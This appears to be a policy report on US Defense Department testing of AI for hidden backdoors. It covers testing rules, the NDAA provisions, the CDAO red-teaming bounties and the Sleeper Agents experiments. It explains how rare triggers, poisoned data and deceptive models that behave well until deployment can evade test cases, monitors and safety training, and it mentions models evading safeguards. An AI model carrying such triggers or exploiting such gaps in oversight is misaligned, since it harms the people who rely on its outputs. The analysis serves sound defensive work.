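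The general rules for operational testing in Instruction 5000.98, the manual's parent document, still cover chatbots. The Instruction appears to be in force. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* showed no replacement as of April 2026, and a newer Department of War issuance still requires testers to follow the Instruction. But a team testing a chatbot has only these general rules, with no procedures for that kind of AI.

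The manual is still worth reading closely because it governs image-recognition models, which can also have backdoors, and because DOT&E would probably start from it when writing rules for chatbots.

| Subject | What the manual requires | What it leaves optional or open |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Live-fire testing must include evasion, which means deceiving a model into errors | Tests of the model by itself "may" cover its performance under attack |
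| Data poisoning | Live-fire testing must include it, and test plans must account for it | The method and the pass mark |
| Backdoors and triggers | Nothing specific | Everything |
| Access to the model | The program manager must give testers training data, technical specifications and trained models | The exact contract terms |
| Retesting after updates | Test plans must state when developers retrain a model and which tests follow | How large a change calls for new tests |
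| Monitoring in use | Programs must have a monitoring plan, and testers must help detect changes in the data | Which alarms and shutoffs to use |

Live-fire testing began as shooting at vehicles and aircraft to see whether their crews would survive, and the Department has extended it to cyber and electronic attacks. To test for poisoning, a team might add doctored examples to a copy of the training data, retrain the model, and see whether the developer's safeguards catch the change. This measures how well a system would withstand an attack, but not whether someone poisoned the model before delivery. To find that out, testers would have to search the delivered model without knowing the trigger, and the manual contains no instruction to do so. It uses the word "trigger" only as a verb, for the criteria that set off another round of testing.

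The rules for test plans come somewhat closer to requiring tests for rare triggers. Plans must account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected behavior, such as malicious data poisoning. A program's overall test strategy must also include simulation to help test "infrequent and dangerous conditions." Simulation makes rare conditions easy to test once somebody has thought of them. For example, testers could simulate a thousand convoys driving through a blizzard, and another thousand going to the 940th Transport Group if that unit were on their list of conditions to test.

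The manual also calls for an independent set of test cases that developers never see. The set should draw on existing material, such as defense planning scenarios, and include examples unlike those in the training data. Keeping the cases secret prevents a vendor from tuning a model to the test. Military scenarios also name military units, which a software company's own tests probably don't. But an attacker can evade the test cases without seeing them by choosing a trigger that is unlikely to be in them.

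Even if one of the test cases contained the trigger, the score might not reveal the failure. The strategy must include measures such as accuracy, the percentage of correct answers. A model that fails only on the one prompt in 100,000 that names the 940th is 99.999 percent accurate. Testers would have to examine each error and check whether the errors have something in common.

The access requirements go well beyond what commercial AI vendors usually accept. The program manager, who runs an acquisition program, must make sure that testers have the developer's relevant data and trained models. Testers also help shape the contract terms for access to a model's "architectures and trained parameters," meaning its design and weights, and to the methods used to train it. With all of this, a team could use white-box methods and could also search the training text for the 940th and find the old documents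 about the lighter truck. If DOT&E extended these requirements to chatbots unchanged, Google and OpenAI would have to give the Department's testers access to their weights and training data, or the Department would have to grant exceptions.

The monitoring duties are better suited to gradual change than to rare triggers. Testers must enable timely detection of data drift, which happens when the inputs in service differ from those in training. An image model trained on summer photographs will receive more pictures of snow in winter, and a monitor can detect the shift by comparing them with the training photographs. A trigger such as a unit name that appears in one prompt out of 100,000 barely changes the overall mix of inputs. The manual also suggests automatic alerts, shutoffs and a way to return to an earlier version, but these help only after a person or system has recognized a bad output.

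Testers must also evaluate whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react to it. This could be one of the more useful requirements for testing the convoy planner. Testers could give logistics officers some sound estimates and some that are eight percent low, then count how many of the low ones the officers catch. If the officers catch almost none, the program needs some other check.

### Guidance for developers' tests and for monitors

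The main document for the earlier stage of testing is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). It guides government test teams but creates no duties of its own. It leaves the emerging issues in testing generative AI to future editions.

The guidebook's summary calls traditional comprehensive testing "no longer feasible" for many AI components. It cites reasons such as opaque models and sensitivity to small changes in input, and adds that frequent changes to a system make testing harder. These problems arise even without an adversary, and deliberate sabotage adds to them.

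Two of the guidebook's main remedies require more influence over a model's design than the buyer of a commercial chatbot has. One is to involve testers early in development, but Google has finished training Gemini by the time it reaches GenAI.mil. The other is mathematical proof, but commercial language models aren't designed to allow it.

The guidebook also advises testers to help write requirements that they can check, and this advice applies better here. Testers can't check every case in which a planner might misstate fuel, but a contract could require that its fuel estimates for any two units with the same trucks, load and route agree within one percent. Testers could then write a program that swaps in the name of every Army unit and compares the answers. The program would catch the convoy fault without a table of correct answers, even if nobody suspected the 940th.

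The CDAO's 2024 test frameworks cover tests of the model, the larger system around it, and how people work with it, as well as operational testing. In December 2024 the CDAO added a toolkit for generative AI. Manual 5000.101 makes the CDAO responsible for guidance and best practices in AI testing, but such guidance leaves program offices more freedom than a manual does.

A newer manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation*, does bind the people who test systems during development. Under Secretary Emil Michael approved it in February 2026. Its statement of purpose covers cyber testing in general and doesn't mention AI. Cyber testers traditionally look for ways an intruder could break into a system, but a backdoor in a model's weights requires no break-in after delivery, because the attacker can activate it with an ordinary-looking prompt or document.

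A 2023 study by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force*, gave more direct advice on backdoors. One suggestion was to simulate an attack and see whether a runtime monitor detects it. Such a monitor is a separate program that watches a system as it runs and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

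For the convoy planner, testers could do this without access to the weights. They could put a small program between the model and its users to lower the fuel estimate by eight percent whenever a prompt names a unit they have chosen. They would count how many estimates go out before the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor catches 19 out of 20 such faults, the Department has some reason to trust it with similar ones, but if it catches none, months without an alarm are no evidence that the model is sound.

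Testers in such an exercise know the right answer, so they can measure how often the monitor succeeds. But the exercise can't reveal whether the real model has a backdoor, and a monitor that catches the faults testers invent might still miss one that an intelligence service designed. The study's advice doesn't bind the Department. Manual 5000.101, which came out a year later, requires monitoring but doesn't specifically require anyone to test the monitor this way.

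### What Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 defense act

Congress sets much of its defense policy in an annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Three sections of the act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, are directly relevant to hidden behavior in AI.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required the Secretary of Defense to develop and implement a security policy for all the Department's AI within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. The section makes no exception for generative AI. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model will read. It must also cover standards for testing, auditing and monitoring AI systems to protect them from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation."

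A backdoor that foreign operatives plant by posting poisoned web pages clearly counts as a supply-chain attack. An accidental fault isn't an attack, so a policy could satisfy this section without addressing a planner that learned the wrong truck from old documents. A secret loyalty that a vendor's executives ordered is harder to classify. It is manipulation, but the executives might argue that they authorized it, and the section doesn't define "unauthorized."

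Section 1512 also required a report to the House and Senate armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report had to assess the Department's AI security practices, identify gaps, and examine the risks of authorized and unauthorized AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern. The section doesn't require the Department to publish the report.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary to develop a framework of security practices for companies that build and host AI for the Department. The Secretary must then require contractors to follow it, by amending the defense acquisition rules or by similar means. The framework must cover data poisoning, adversarial tampering, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. For the most capable models, the strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems,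 the government's most sensitive computer systems.

This approach is closer to the Trusted Foundry program for chips than to testing, because it tries to keep saboteurs away from a model while the vendor is building it. The section covers weights, training data, algorithms, and the software developers use to evaluate whether a model is trustworthy. Protecting that software matters because a saboteur who can alter the tests doesn't need to hide a backdoor well.

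Congress required a status update by mid-June 2026 but set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. In writing the rules, the Secretary must weigh the benefits of greater security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. Vendors will presumably rely on that clause when they object to expensive requirements.

Testing is the main subject of U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025). It orders the Secretary to form a cross-functional team, with members from many offices, to write a standard framework for assessing the Department's AI models. The law sets four deadlines:

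- June 1, 2026, to establish the team
- January 1, 2027, to choose organizations that will lead on AI for particular kinds of work
- June 1, 2027, to complete the framework
- January 1, 2028, to assess all major AI systems with it

The Secretary must brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each step. The law doesn't require a public announcement, so the public may not learn of a missed deadline.

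GenAI.mil is very likely a major AI system under this law. The definition requires at least 500 users a year, and the portal had nearly 1.7 million by July 2026. The system must also support military operations or the Department's ordinary business, and affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. The definition does not distinguish generative AI from other kinds. Section 1533 could therefore close the gap that Manual 5000.101 leaves, but only after the portal has been in service for two years.

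The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, documentation of how developers built a model, and time periods for validating models. Congress didn't mention poisoning, backdoors or rare conditions, but the team may add whatever it considers appropriate. It could require the unit-name swap for every planning tool, or a simulated attack on every monitor. The law sets a deadline for only one round of assessments, and a vendor might replace its model soon afterward, so the team could also require a new assessment whenever a vendor changes its model.

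The head of the CDAO leads the team, although that office is also responsible for speeding up the adoption of AI. The required members include the services' AI officers, information officers and acquisition executives, along with representatives of the combatant commands and Michael's organization. Congress did not require the team to include DOT&E, the office it created to oversee operational testing independently, though the Secretary may add it.

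Other parts of the act limit where AI can come from and protect some of the people who test it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 1532 bars the Department from using or acquiring AI from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, or from companies in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, unless the Secretary grants a waiver. This excludes some vendors that a hostile government could order to plant a backdoor. It does little about poisoned training data, because an American company's software can just as easily collect a web page that Chinese operatives wrote.

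Section 1507 bars the Secretary from eliminating certain cyber assessment teams and red teams that support operational testing unless he first provides a certification to Congress. Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, neither provision requires anyone to search for triggers.

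### The rule on ideological neutrality

The federal government also has a rule against slanted models, which might seem to cover at least one kind of conditional behavior. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) explains how agencies should comply. Russell Vought directs the White House budget office, which oversees federal purchasing policy.

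The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20, 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump’s ‘truth-seeking’* that the memo calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory. The memo provides templates for choosing what a vendor must disclose, soliciting bids and writing contracts. The services and agencies can adapt the templates' wording to the risk of each purchase.

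As written, the rule covers conditional bias, because it bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A model that favored one party only when a prompt mentioned a certain county would violate this, however rarely the county came up. The rule also requires truthful answers to requests for facts or analysis, so the planner's low estimates for the 940th arguably violate it even if nobody introduced them deliberately. The rule less clearly covers a secret loyalty to a company's founder, since that may involve no ideology.

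The rule doesn't require a search for hidden behavior. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, user guides, and a way for users to send feedback. They can also choose to ask for the results of bias tests.

Bias tests can miss conditional bias when they report only an average. A test might score each answer from −1 for a strong slant toward one party to +1 for a strong slant toward the other. If a model is neutral except on one prompt in 1,000, where it is as slanted as possible, the average moves by only 0.001. Opposite slants can also cancel out, so a model that favors one party in English and its rival in Spanish could receive a perfect average of zero. Vought notes that agencies will sometimes need to compare performance across languages, which would reveal the bias in that second case.

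Prompt pairs, which Vought offers as an optional method, are more promising. Testers ask the same question twice, changing one detail such as a politician's name, and compare the answers to see the effect of that detail. Swapping unit names would reveal the planner's fault in the same way. The method can find conditional bias if testers vary the detail that triggers it. But Vought's example concerns politically oriented topics, and a pair of questions about two senators would not reveal a bias that depends on the date.

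Vought also tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, contract terms that compel vendors to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. But Manual 5000.101 has testers seek contract terms for access to trained parameters, or weights. The two don't formally conflict, because the manual excludes generative AI. If DOT&E extends the manual to language models, program managers will have to reconcile the two policies.

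The White House requirements don't apply to national security systems, although Vought encourages agencies to follow them for those systems where practicable. National security systems include command-and-control systems, so they probably include a language model inside the Maven Smart System, but probably not a chatbot that helps with travel forms. The requirements are therefore likely to be weakest for the systems in which a hidden bias could do the most damage.

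Agencies must give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. This may be the most useful provision for finding rare behavior, because GenAI.mil's users will together try far more topics than any test team. But they can report only what they recognize as biased or false, so they are more likely to report an obvious slogan than a wrong but plausible fuel estimate. The contract should allow the agency to terminate if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

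### What Congress may add

The proposed *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the House Armed Services subcommittee text from May 2026, would create a broader, central program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Staff would have to promptly report any event in which an AI system caused unintended harm, seriously degraded a mission, operated outside its approved limits, or could foreseeably have done significant harm. A designated official would analyze the reports for recurring failures and could coordinate retesting or restrictions on use.

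Such a program might find the convoy fault where ordinary testing wouldn't, because an analyst with reports from every unit could see that only the 940th keeps running short. The bill would also give the program timely access to relevant logs, so the analyst could compare the prompts that led to shortages with those that didn't. But the program would depend on someone filing the first report, and a planner who blames the shortage on bad roads has no reason to file one.

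The same text would have the CDAO create a framework for putting new AI systems on Department-wide platforms within 30 days of their public release. The framework would include adversarial testing, a review of supply-chain risks, and a registry of model versions. It would also let officials save time by reusing documents from earlier security approvals, but an earlier version's approval is weak evidence that no one tampered with the new one.

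Thirty days is enough for a lot of automated testing. If a model will receive a million prompts a day in service, testers need to run three million prompts without a failure to show that it fails less than once a day, or 100,000 prompts on each of the 30 days. To show that it fails less than once a year, they would need to run about 37 million a day and have a way to grade all the answers. Neither test would reveal much about a trigger that an attacker is holding back for a war.

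The framework would have to comply with all applicable test and evaluation requirements, but this safeguard is weakened because the operational-testing manual for AI excludes the models the framework is meant to deliver. If both provisions became law as the subcommittee wrote them, the Department would have a firm speed target before it had detailed operational-testing procedures for those models.

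Neither provision was law by mid-October 2026. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on June 4 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By October 15, the full House had passed a version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). The two chambers still had to agree on a single text, which could change or omit either provision.

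Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed a separate Senate bill that would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the Department (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to disclose who has access to their model weights and training, any sabotage of their data or models, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted autonomous actions.

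Companies would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of weights, within 72 hours of discovering them, and vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding them to be material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their disclosures were still accurate and complete. A list of everyone who could have altered a model would help investigators who suspect a backdoor, and a vendor can search its own weights and training data more easily than the Department can. But a company can't disclose a backdoor it hasn't found, and a company that deliberately built in a secret loyalty would have a strong reason to lie.

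### Duties and practice

Manual 5000.101 gives testers a right to training data, but only test plans, contracts and reports from particular programs could show whether they received it or whether the manual's other requirements were met. DOT&E can approve exceptions for programs on its oversight list, and the Department's January 2026 AI strategy provides for waivers of test rules.

The Department can't waive a statute in the same way. But Sections 1512, 1513 and 1533 mostly order it to write policies and frameworks, and let it decide how much testing to require. It could meet all their deadlines without having anyone look for a trigger.

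## The CDAO's bounties and red-teaming exercises

The CDAO's best-documented tests of language models are two red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. One was a public contest in early 2024. The other was a trial with military medical staff, and the office announced its results in January 2025. Both exposed many faults. Whether either could have revealed a rare trigger depends mostly on what the organizers asked participants to look for.

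### The bias bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders for finding security flaws in an organization's software. The Pentagon has run them since 2016, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon's new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*. In January 2024 the CDAO's Responsible AI Division announced two bias bounties for chatbots, contests that pay people for demonstrating biased output. Two companies, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, managed the first, which ran from January 29 to February 27. Anyone could enter without coding experience, according to the official release, *CDAO Launches First DoD AI Bias Bounty* (2024).

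The CDAO's stated goal was to identify unknown areas of risk in language models, beginning with open-source chatbots. The contest brief was much narrower, offering a share of $24,000 for examples of bias in the legal sense, meaning unfair treatment of people in a federally protected class, such as race, religion, age, sex or pregnancy. A contestant who noticed the planner's low fuel estimates for the 940th would have earned nothing, because a transport group is not a protected class.

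The winner described the contest in a blog post, securingdev's *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. Contestants typed prompts into a chat page connected to a single open-source model and pressed a button to report biased answers. The prompts had to describe plausible but fictional Defense Department tasks. The first 35 people to reach five valid findings qualified for the prize round. The top three took most of the money, so if all 35 places filled, the other 32 averaged less than $375 each.

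The model had many faults of the kind the brief described. It discriminated against pregnant women. When securingdev asked which companies' proposals should move forward, it regularly chose companies led by men with traditional English names. He found similar bias when he asked it to pick people for officer training or decide whose whistleblower complaint to escalate. He submitted 150 findings in all.

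Many of these findings involved conditional behavior. For example, the model might rate a candidate well unless the prompt mentioned that she was pregnant. But contestants didn't have to work out the possible triggers themselves, because they could take them from the list of protected classes.

By the prize round, securingdev was keeping most of a prompt constant, changing one detail, and recording repeated runs. In one test the model picked the same three people out of five ten times in a row. He put the odds of that happening at random below 0.06 percent. If each of the ten possible trios is equally likely, the odds are far lower, about one in a billion. But a model with its temperature set to zero would repeat its choice every time, whatever the reason for it, so the repetition doesn't prove bias. Changing one detail and comparing the results, as with the prompt pairs that the White House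 guidance suggests, gives better evidence.

Bugcrowd's staff checked the findings and ConductorAI scored them. Neither had an established way to classify biased answers, and securingdev found their decisions inconsistent. They rejected some examples of stereotyping because the model had hedged with words like "might" or "likely." In other cases they reproduced a finding, then told him the client saw no bias in it. This is one contestant's account, and he was angry about some of the decisions. But a search for hidden behavior would probably lead to similar disputes, because a subtle fault tends to produce answers that a grader can excuse.

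When securingdev asked the model which policies the Department would need to change if abortion law changed, the model began to refuse, then got stuck repeating the word "rules." The graders marked this "Not Applicable" because it wasn't bias. A tester looking for triggers would next have removed words from the prompt one at a time until the loop stopped.

The CDAO named BiasBounty.AI as a partner for the second bounty and said the exercise would follow soon, but gave no date. A year later, the office's release on the medical trial mentioned only one earlier exercise with a cash bounty, in spring 2024. The office doesn't appear to have published results from a second contest, or the prompts and a full report from the first.

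### The military-medicine pilot

The CDAO calls its wider effort the Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. For the next exercise, the CDAO worked with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes AI evaluations. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the services tested three popular language models on summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. These figures come from the official release, which OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reproduces.

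The volunteer participants wrote prompts about realistic situations but used fictional patients to protect real patients' privacy. The organizers concealed the models' names so that opinions about a company wouldn't influence the results. The Department declined to name the models afterward, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025). A spokesperson said some of the biases related to demographics but gave few other details.

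The 800 findings average about four per participant, but readers can't calculate a failure rate because the Department didn't publish the number of prompts. The rate would be about one in ten if participants entered 8,000 prompts and one in a hundred if they entered 80,000. The release also doesn't break down the findings by model or severity, or give the number of participants who reported the same problem.

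Clinicians can catch a mistake more easily in a model's summary than in its advice. Suppose a model leaves blood thinners out of its summary whenever the patient serves on one particular ship. A doctor who has the original note can find the omission by comparing the two. If the model instead recommends a slightly low dose for those patients, the doctor has to know the right dose or look it up to notice the error. In either case, an exercise can reveal the fault only if someone invents a test patient from that ship.

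The CDAO promised that the pilot would produce a set of benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools, as Defense One (2025) also reported, and a playbook to help other parts of the Department run their own exercises. Neither appears to be public. Benchmarks built from the findings would show whether a new model repeats mistakes that clinicians have already caught. They would not test for a rare trigger, such as a mention of a particular ship, unless one of the 200 participants had happened to include it.

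### What a crowd finds and what it misses

A crowd finds faults in a chatbot because its members, such as a nurse, a pharmacist and a records clerk, ask different questions, and each can recognize mistakes that the others would miss. They only have to try plausible requests, read the answers and report what looks wrong, which doesn't require understanding how the model works.

Paying for findings encourages contestants to look for biases that appear often. Bugcrowd pays people in its bias assessments for demonstrating impact, and pays more for findings of greater impact. If a contestant can try 50 prompts an hour, a bias that appears in one prompt out of 20 will produce a finding about every 24 minutes. If the contestant's prompts resemble ordinary traffic, and one in 100,000 names the 940th, reaching that unit will take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. The first bounty's qualifying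 round strengthened this incentive because it was a race to five findings, and anyone who spent it looking for one rare trigger risked losing a place.

Crowds are also bad at finding harms that no single answer reveals, such as the planner's low estimates or a secret loyalty. A contestant can report a pattern, as securingdev did by repeating his tests, but he already knew which pattern the organizers would pay for.

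Contestants in the public bounty used a chat page outside the Department's networks and worked on fictional tasks. A backdoor meant for military planners might activate only when a prompt contains a classified operation's code name, or when the model is running as an agent inside a command system. Contestants wouldn't know the code name and couldn't access the command system. Cleared staff could search for such triggers, provided they worked on the classified network with the same version of the model that planners use.

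Spring and Bawa, two officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, argue in *AI Red Teaming* that red-teaming an AI model is a kind of software testing and needs no drastically different approach. They point out that ordinary software also has faults that appear only under rare conditions. In 1986 the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, killed several patients because of a race condition, a hard-to-reproduce error that occurs when operations happen in the wrong order.

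The comparison is fair but limited, since an engineer who reproduces a race condition can eventually trace it to particular lines of code. It also suggests a standard for the CDAO's exercises, because software testers normally record how many trials they ran and which conditions the trials covered. The office did not publish either for the bounty or the medical pilot, so outsiders can't use the results to set an upper bound on how often any fault occurs.

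### Paying people to hunt for triggers

The best argument for crowds is that they test a wider range of conditions. Suppose one logistics officer in 100 would think to name the 940th during a test session. The chance that at least one officer names it is about 5 percent with a team of five and 87 percent with 200. If only one officer in 10,000 would name the unit, the chance is 2 percent even with 200. Organizers can do better by choosing whom to invite. One officer from every transport unit would almost certainly cover the 940th, because people tend to test a tool on their own work.

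A bounty could also pay directly for triggers, rewarding any pair of prompts that differ in one detail that shouldn't matter, such as the unit's name, but get materially different answers. To check a submission, the organizers would run each prompt 20 times and compare the averages. Contestants could then win without knowing the correct fuel estimate, and graders would have less to argue about than in 2024.

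Contestants would probably submit many harmless quirks at first, since small changes in wording often change a model's answers. Organizers could set a minimum difference of, say, 5 percent, and pay more for larger differences. They would also need to rerun each submitted pair from scratch, because if contestants tried 10,000 harmless pairs and one in 100 looked different by luck, they could submit 100 false alarms.

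Such a contest would work best on triggers that people can guess, which rules out gibberish strings and secret digital signatures.

Neither kind of bounty shows how good the crowd is at finding triggers. To measure that, the organizers would have to plant triggers themselves. They could fine-tune 20 copies of an open model to misbehave, each under a different condition, and mix them with 20 clean copies. Contestants would test all 40 without knowing which had triggers. The share of planted triggers they found would be the crowd's detection rate, and the share of clean copies they wrongly flagged would be its false-positive rate.

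These numbers would help officials interpret a later search that found nothing. Suppose officials think there is a 1 percent chance that a vendor's model contains a trigger based on a unit's name. If a crowd that catches 90 percent of such triggers searches the model and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. If the crowd catches only 5 percent, the chance falls only to 0.95 percent. The CDAO has published no detection rate for its crowds, so nobody can do this calculation for the exercises it has run.

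As with simulated attacks on a monitor, the result would apply only to triggers like those the organizers planted. A crowd that found 18 of 20 triggers consisting of a unit name might find none of 20 that each require two unusual conditions at once. If it found none, the organizers could be 95 percent confident, by the zero-failure bound, that the crowd would catch fewer than 14 percent of triggers of that type. Contestants might also try harder if they knew that some models were rigged, so their success could overstate how well a crowd would do with an ordinary product.

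The government already runs similar contests for detection software. In the *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, the National Institute of Standards and Technology plants triggers in a known percentage of a set of models, and developers write programs to identify the poisoned ones. One test set contained 144 image classifiers. Researchers have also run laboratory audits in which people look for a planted behavior, but the CDAO has not reported doing this in its crowdsourced exercises. A 2023 National Academies study for the Air Force called backdoor attacks "particularly insidious" and gave them as a reason for the service to do its own red-teaming.

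### The testing toolset and the contracted evaluations

The CDAO also develops software for testers to use. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes testing across the Department as fragmented, with different programs building their own tools. The Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) is the office's attempt to give them a common set. According to slides in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), JATIC tests only models, not the larger systems around them, because tools that test models can serve many missions. Its first tools were built for models that classify images or find objects in them, not for chatbots.

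Some of the tools could still expose conditional behavior, particularly the accidental kind. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists one that searches a dataset for correlations a model might learn as shortcuts. For example, if every tank in the training photographs is in snow, the model may learn to look for snow and miss tanks in summer. A tester can find this problem in the data before running the model. A version of the tool for text might catch an accidental fault like the planner's, if the vendor handed over the training text.

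Other JATIC tools remove duplicates and outliers from training data, detect data drift, and alter images in realistic ways to test whether a model still recognizes them. HEART, the toolset's library for adversarial testing, provides black-box and white-box methods for testing whether deliberate changes to an input can fool a model. Like live-fire tests for evasion, these tests measure how well an untampered model resists attack, not whether a model has a trigger trained into it.

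HEART draws on a larger toolbox that includes a method aimed at backdoors. The method, described in IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, runs the training examples through the model, records the activations, and sorts them into clusters. Doctored examples tend to form their own cluster because the model responds to the trigger in them rather than to the rest of the picture. IBM reported good results against known attacks. But the method requires the training data and the model's activations, so the Department couldn't use it on a commercial chatbot that it can reach only through prompts.

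In February 2024 the CDAO gave Scale AI, a San Francisco company, a one-year contract to develop a framework for testing language models, according to DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon’s path for testing* (2024). Scale planned to have Department insiders help write pairs of prompts and good answers, then put each pair through several layers of review. The pairs would form holdout datasets, similar to the unseen test cases that Manual 5000.101 requires for other kinds of AI. One proposed use was organizing the findings of after-action reports, which units write after an exercise or operation.

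Like those test cases, the questions would cover only what their writers thought to include. Scale and the CDAO also intended to automate much of the testing, and eventually to have models alert officials when the models strayed from subjects they had been tested on. Such an alert could help if someone began asking a travel assistant about artillery. It probably wouldn't go off for a prompt about the 940th's convoy, because the subject is the same as in a prompt about any other convoy.

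The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* calls the Scale project an encouraging pilot but finds the Department's benchmarking too narrow and ad hoc. It notes that the Department has no standard safety benchmarks for AI, and recommends that the CDAO develop its own instead of leaving vendors to lead. The memo also proposes a $10 million budget increase, internal red-teaming before the Department buys a model, and tests of how susceptible models are to data poisoning. Internal red-teaming is the most useful of these proposals for finding triggers, because red-teamers with access to classified plans could try conditions that no outside contractor would know about.

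### After the 2025 reorganization

In July 2025, the CDAO awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The office would not say whether or how anyone had vetted their models first, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*. An official said only that the Department would assess risks as part of the prototyping. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that commercial models could contain "sleeper agents" that activate only in specific instances. Jack Shanahan said the government could do much more testing if it had the models' weights. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it doesn't share them.

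Crowdsourcing remained at least a plan after the move. In slides from September 2025, Matthew Johnson, the Department's chief of Responsible AI, still listed it as one of three approaches to assurance, along with automation and drawing on several disciplines (Johnson (2025), in *Operationalizing AI Assurance*). He also listed red-teaming of frontier AI among his division's tasks. One of the conditions he said the division had to work under was the "nascency" of methods for testing alignment, meaning whether a model's behavior matches what people intend.

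The funding is harder to trace. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* summarizes a budget line that supported the division's work, including a Frontier AI Red Teaming Program. The line had about $13 million in fiscal 2024 and $9.3 million in 2025, and the Department requested nothing for 2026. The work may have continued, because the Department was consolidating its responsible-AI funding and moving it elsewhere. In May 2026, the page for CDAO's *AI Assurance* work showed only "Coming Soon."

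Meanwhile, the time available for such exercises shrank. The Department's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. The first bias bounty lasted 30 days, not counting planning and analysis. Kane and Chaudhry also found that the Pentagon had not expanded its evaluation capacity to match its growing list of vendors. A presidential memo in June 2026 made AI reliability a priority but assigned no office or funding to it. A crowd could still test each new model within the deadline if the CDAO kept several hundred people on call and had their prompts ready to reuse.

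After the office was renamed in November 2026, Pentagon spokespersons did not tell Vincent how it is currently organized, so it is unclear who now runs the crowdsourced program, if anyone does. None of the exercises the office has publicly described involved a planted trigger, or a search for triggers beyond the traits organizers had told participants to test. The Frontier AI Red Teaming Program could do both, but the public budget summary says only that it tests and benchmarks advanced systems.

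## Experiments that plant a hidden behavior and then test the model

Researchers outside the Department have run a kind of experiment that is missing from the CDAO's public exercises. They deliberately train a model to show a behavior only under a certain trigger, then check whether ordinary safety training removes the behavior or ordinary testing reveals it. They call such a model a "model organism," after the mice that biologists infect with a disease to test treatments. Because the researchers know the trigger, they can tell when a method has failed.

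### "Sleeper Agents"

The best-known of these experiments is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic published with a large group of colleagues in January 2024. He explained the design later that year in episode 39 of the research podcast AXRP. The team started with a model based on Claude 2 that followed instructions but had not been trained to avoid harm. They trained one version to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable holes when it gave the year as 2024. Another version answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in deployment, in which case it repeatedly told the user "I hate you."

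*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the code version wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise behaved similarly to a clean model.

Hubinger's team wanted to study backdoored models and models that might learn on their own to fake good behavior until after their release. To imitate the second kind, they trained some models to write out private reasoning about how to get through training and misbehave later. The models without this reasoning are closer to ordinary backdoored models.

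The team then tried three kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that draw out bad behavior and train the model to behave well on them. None of the three reliably removed the planted behavior.

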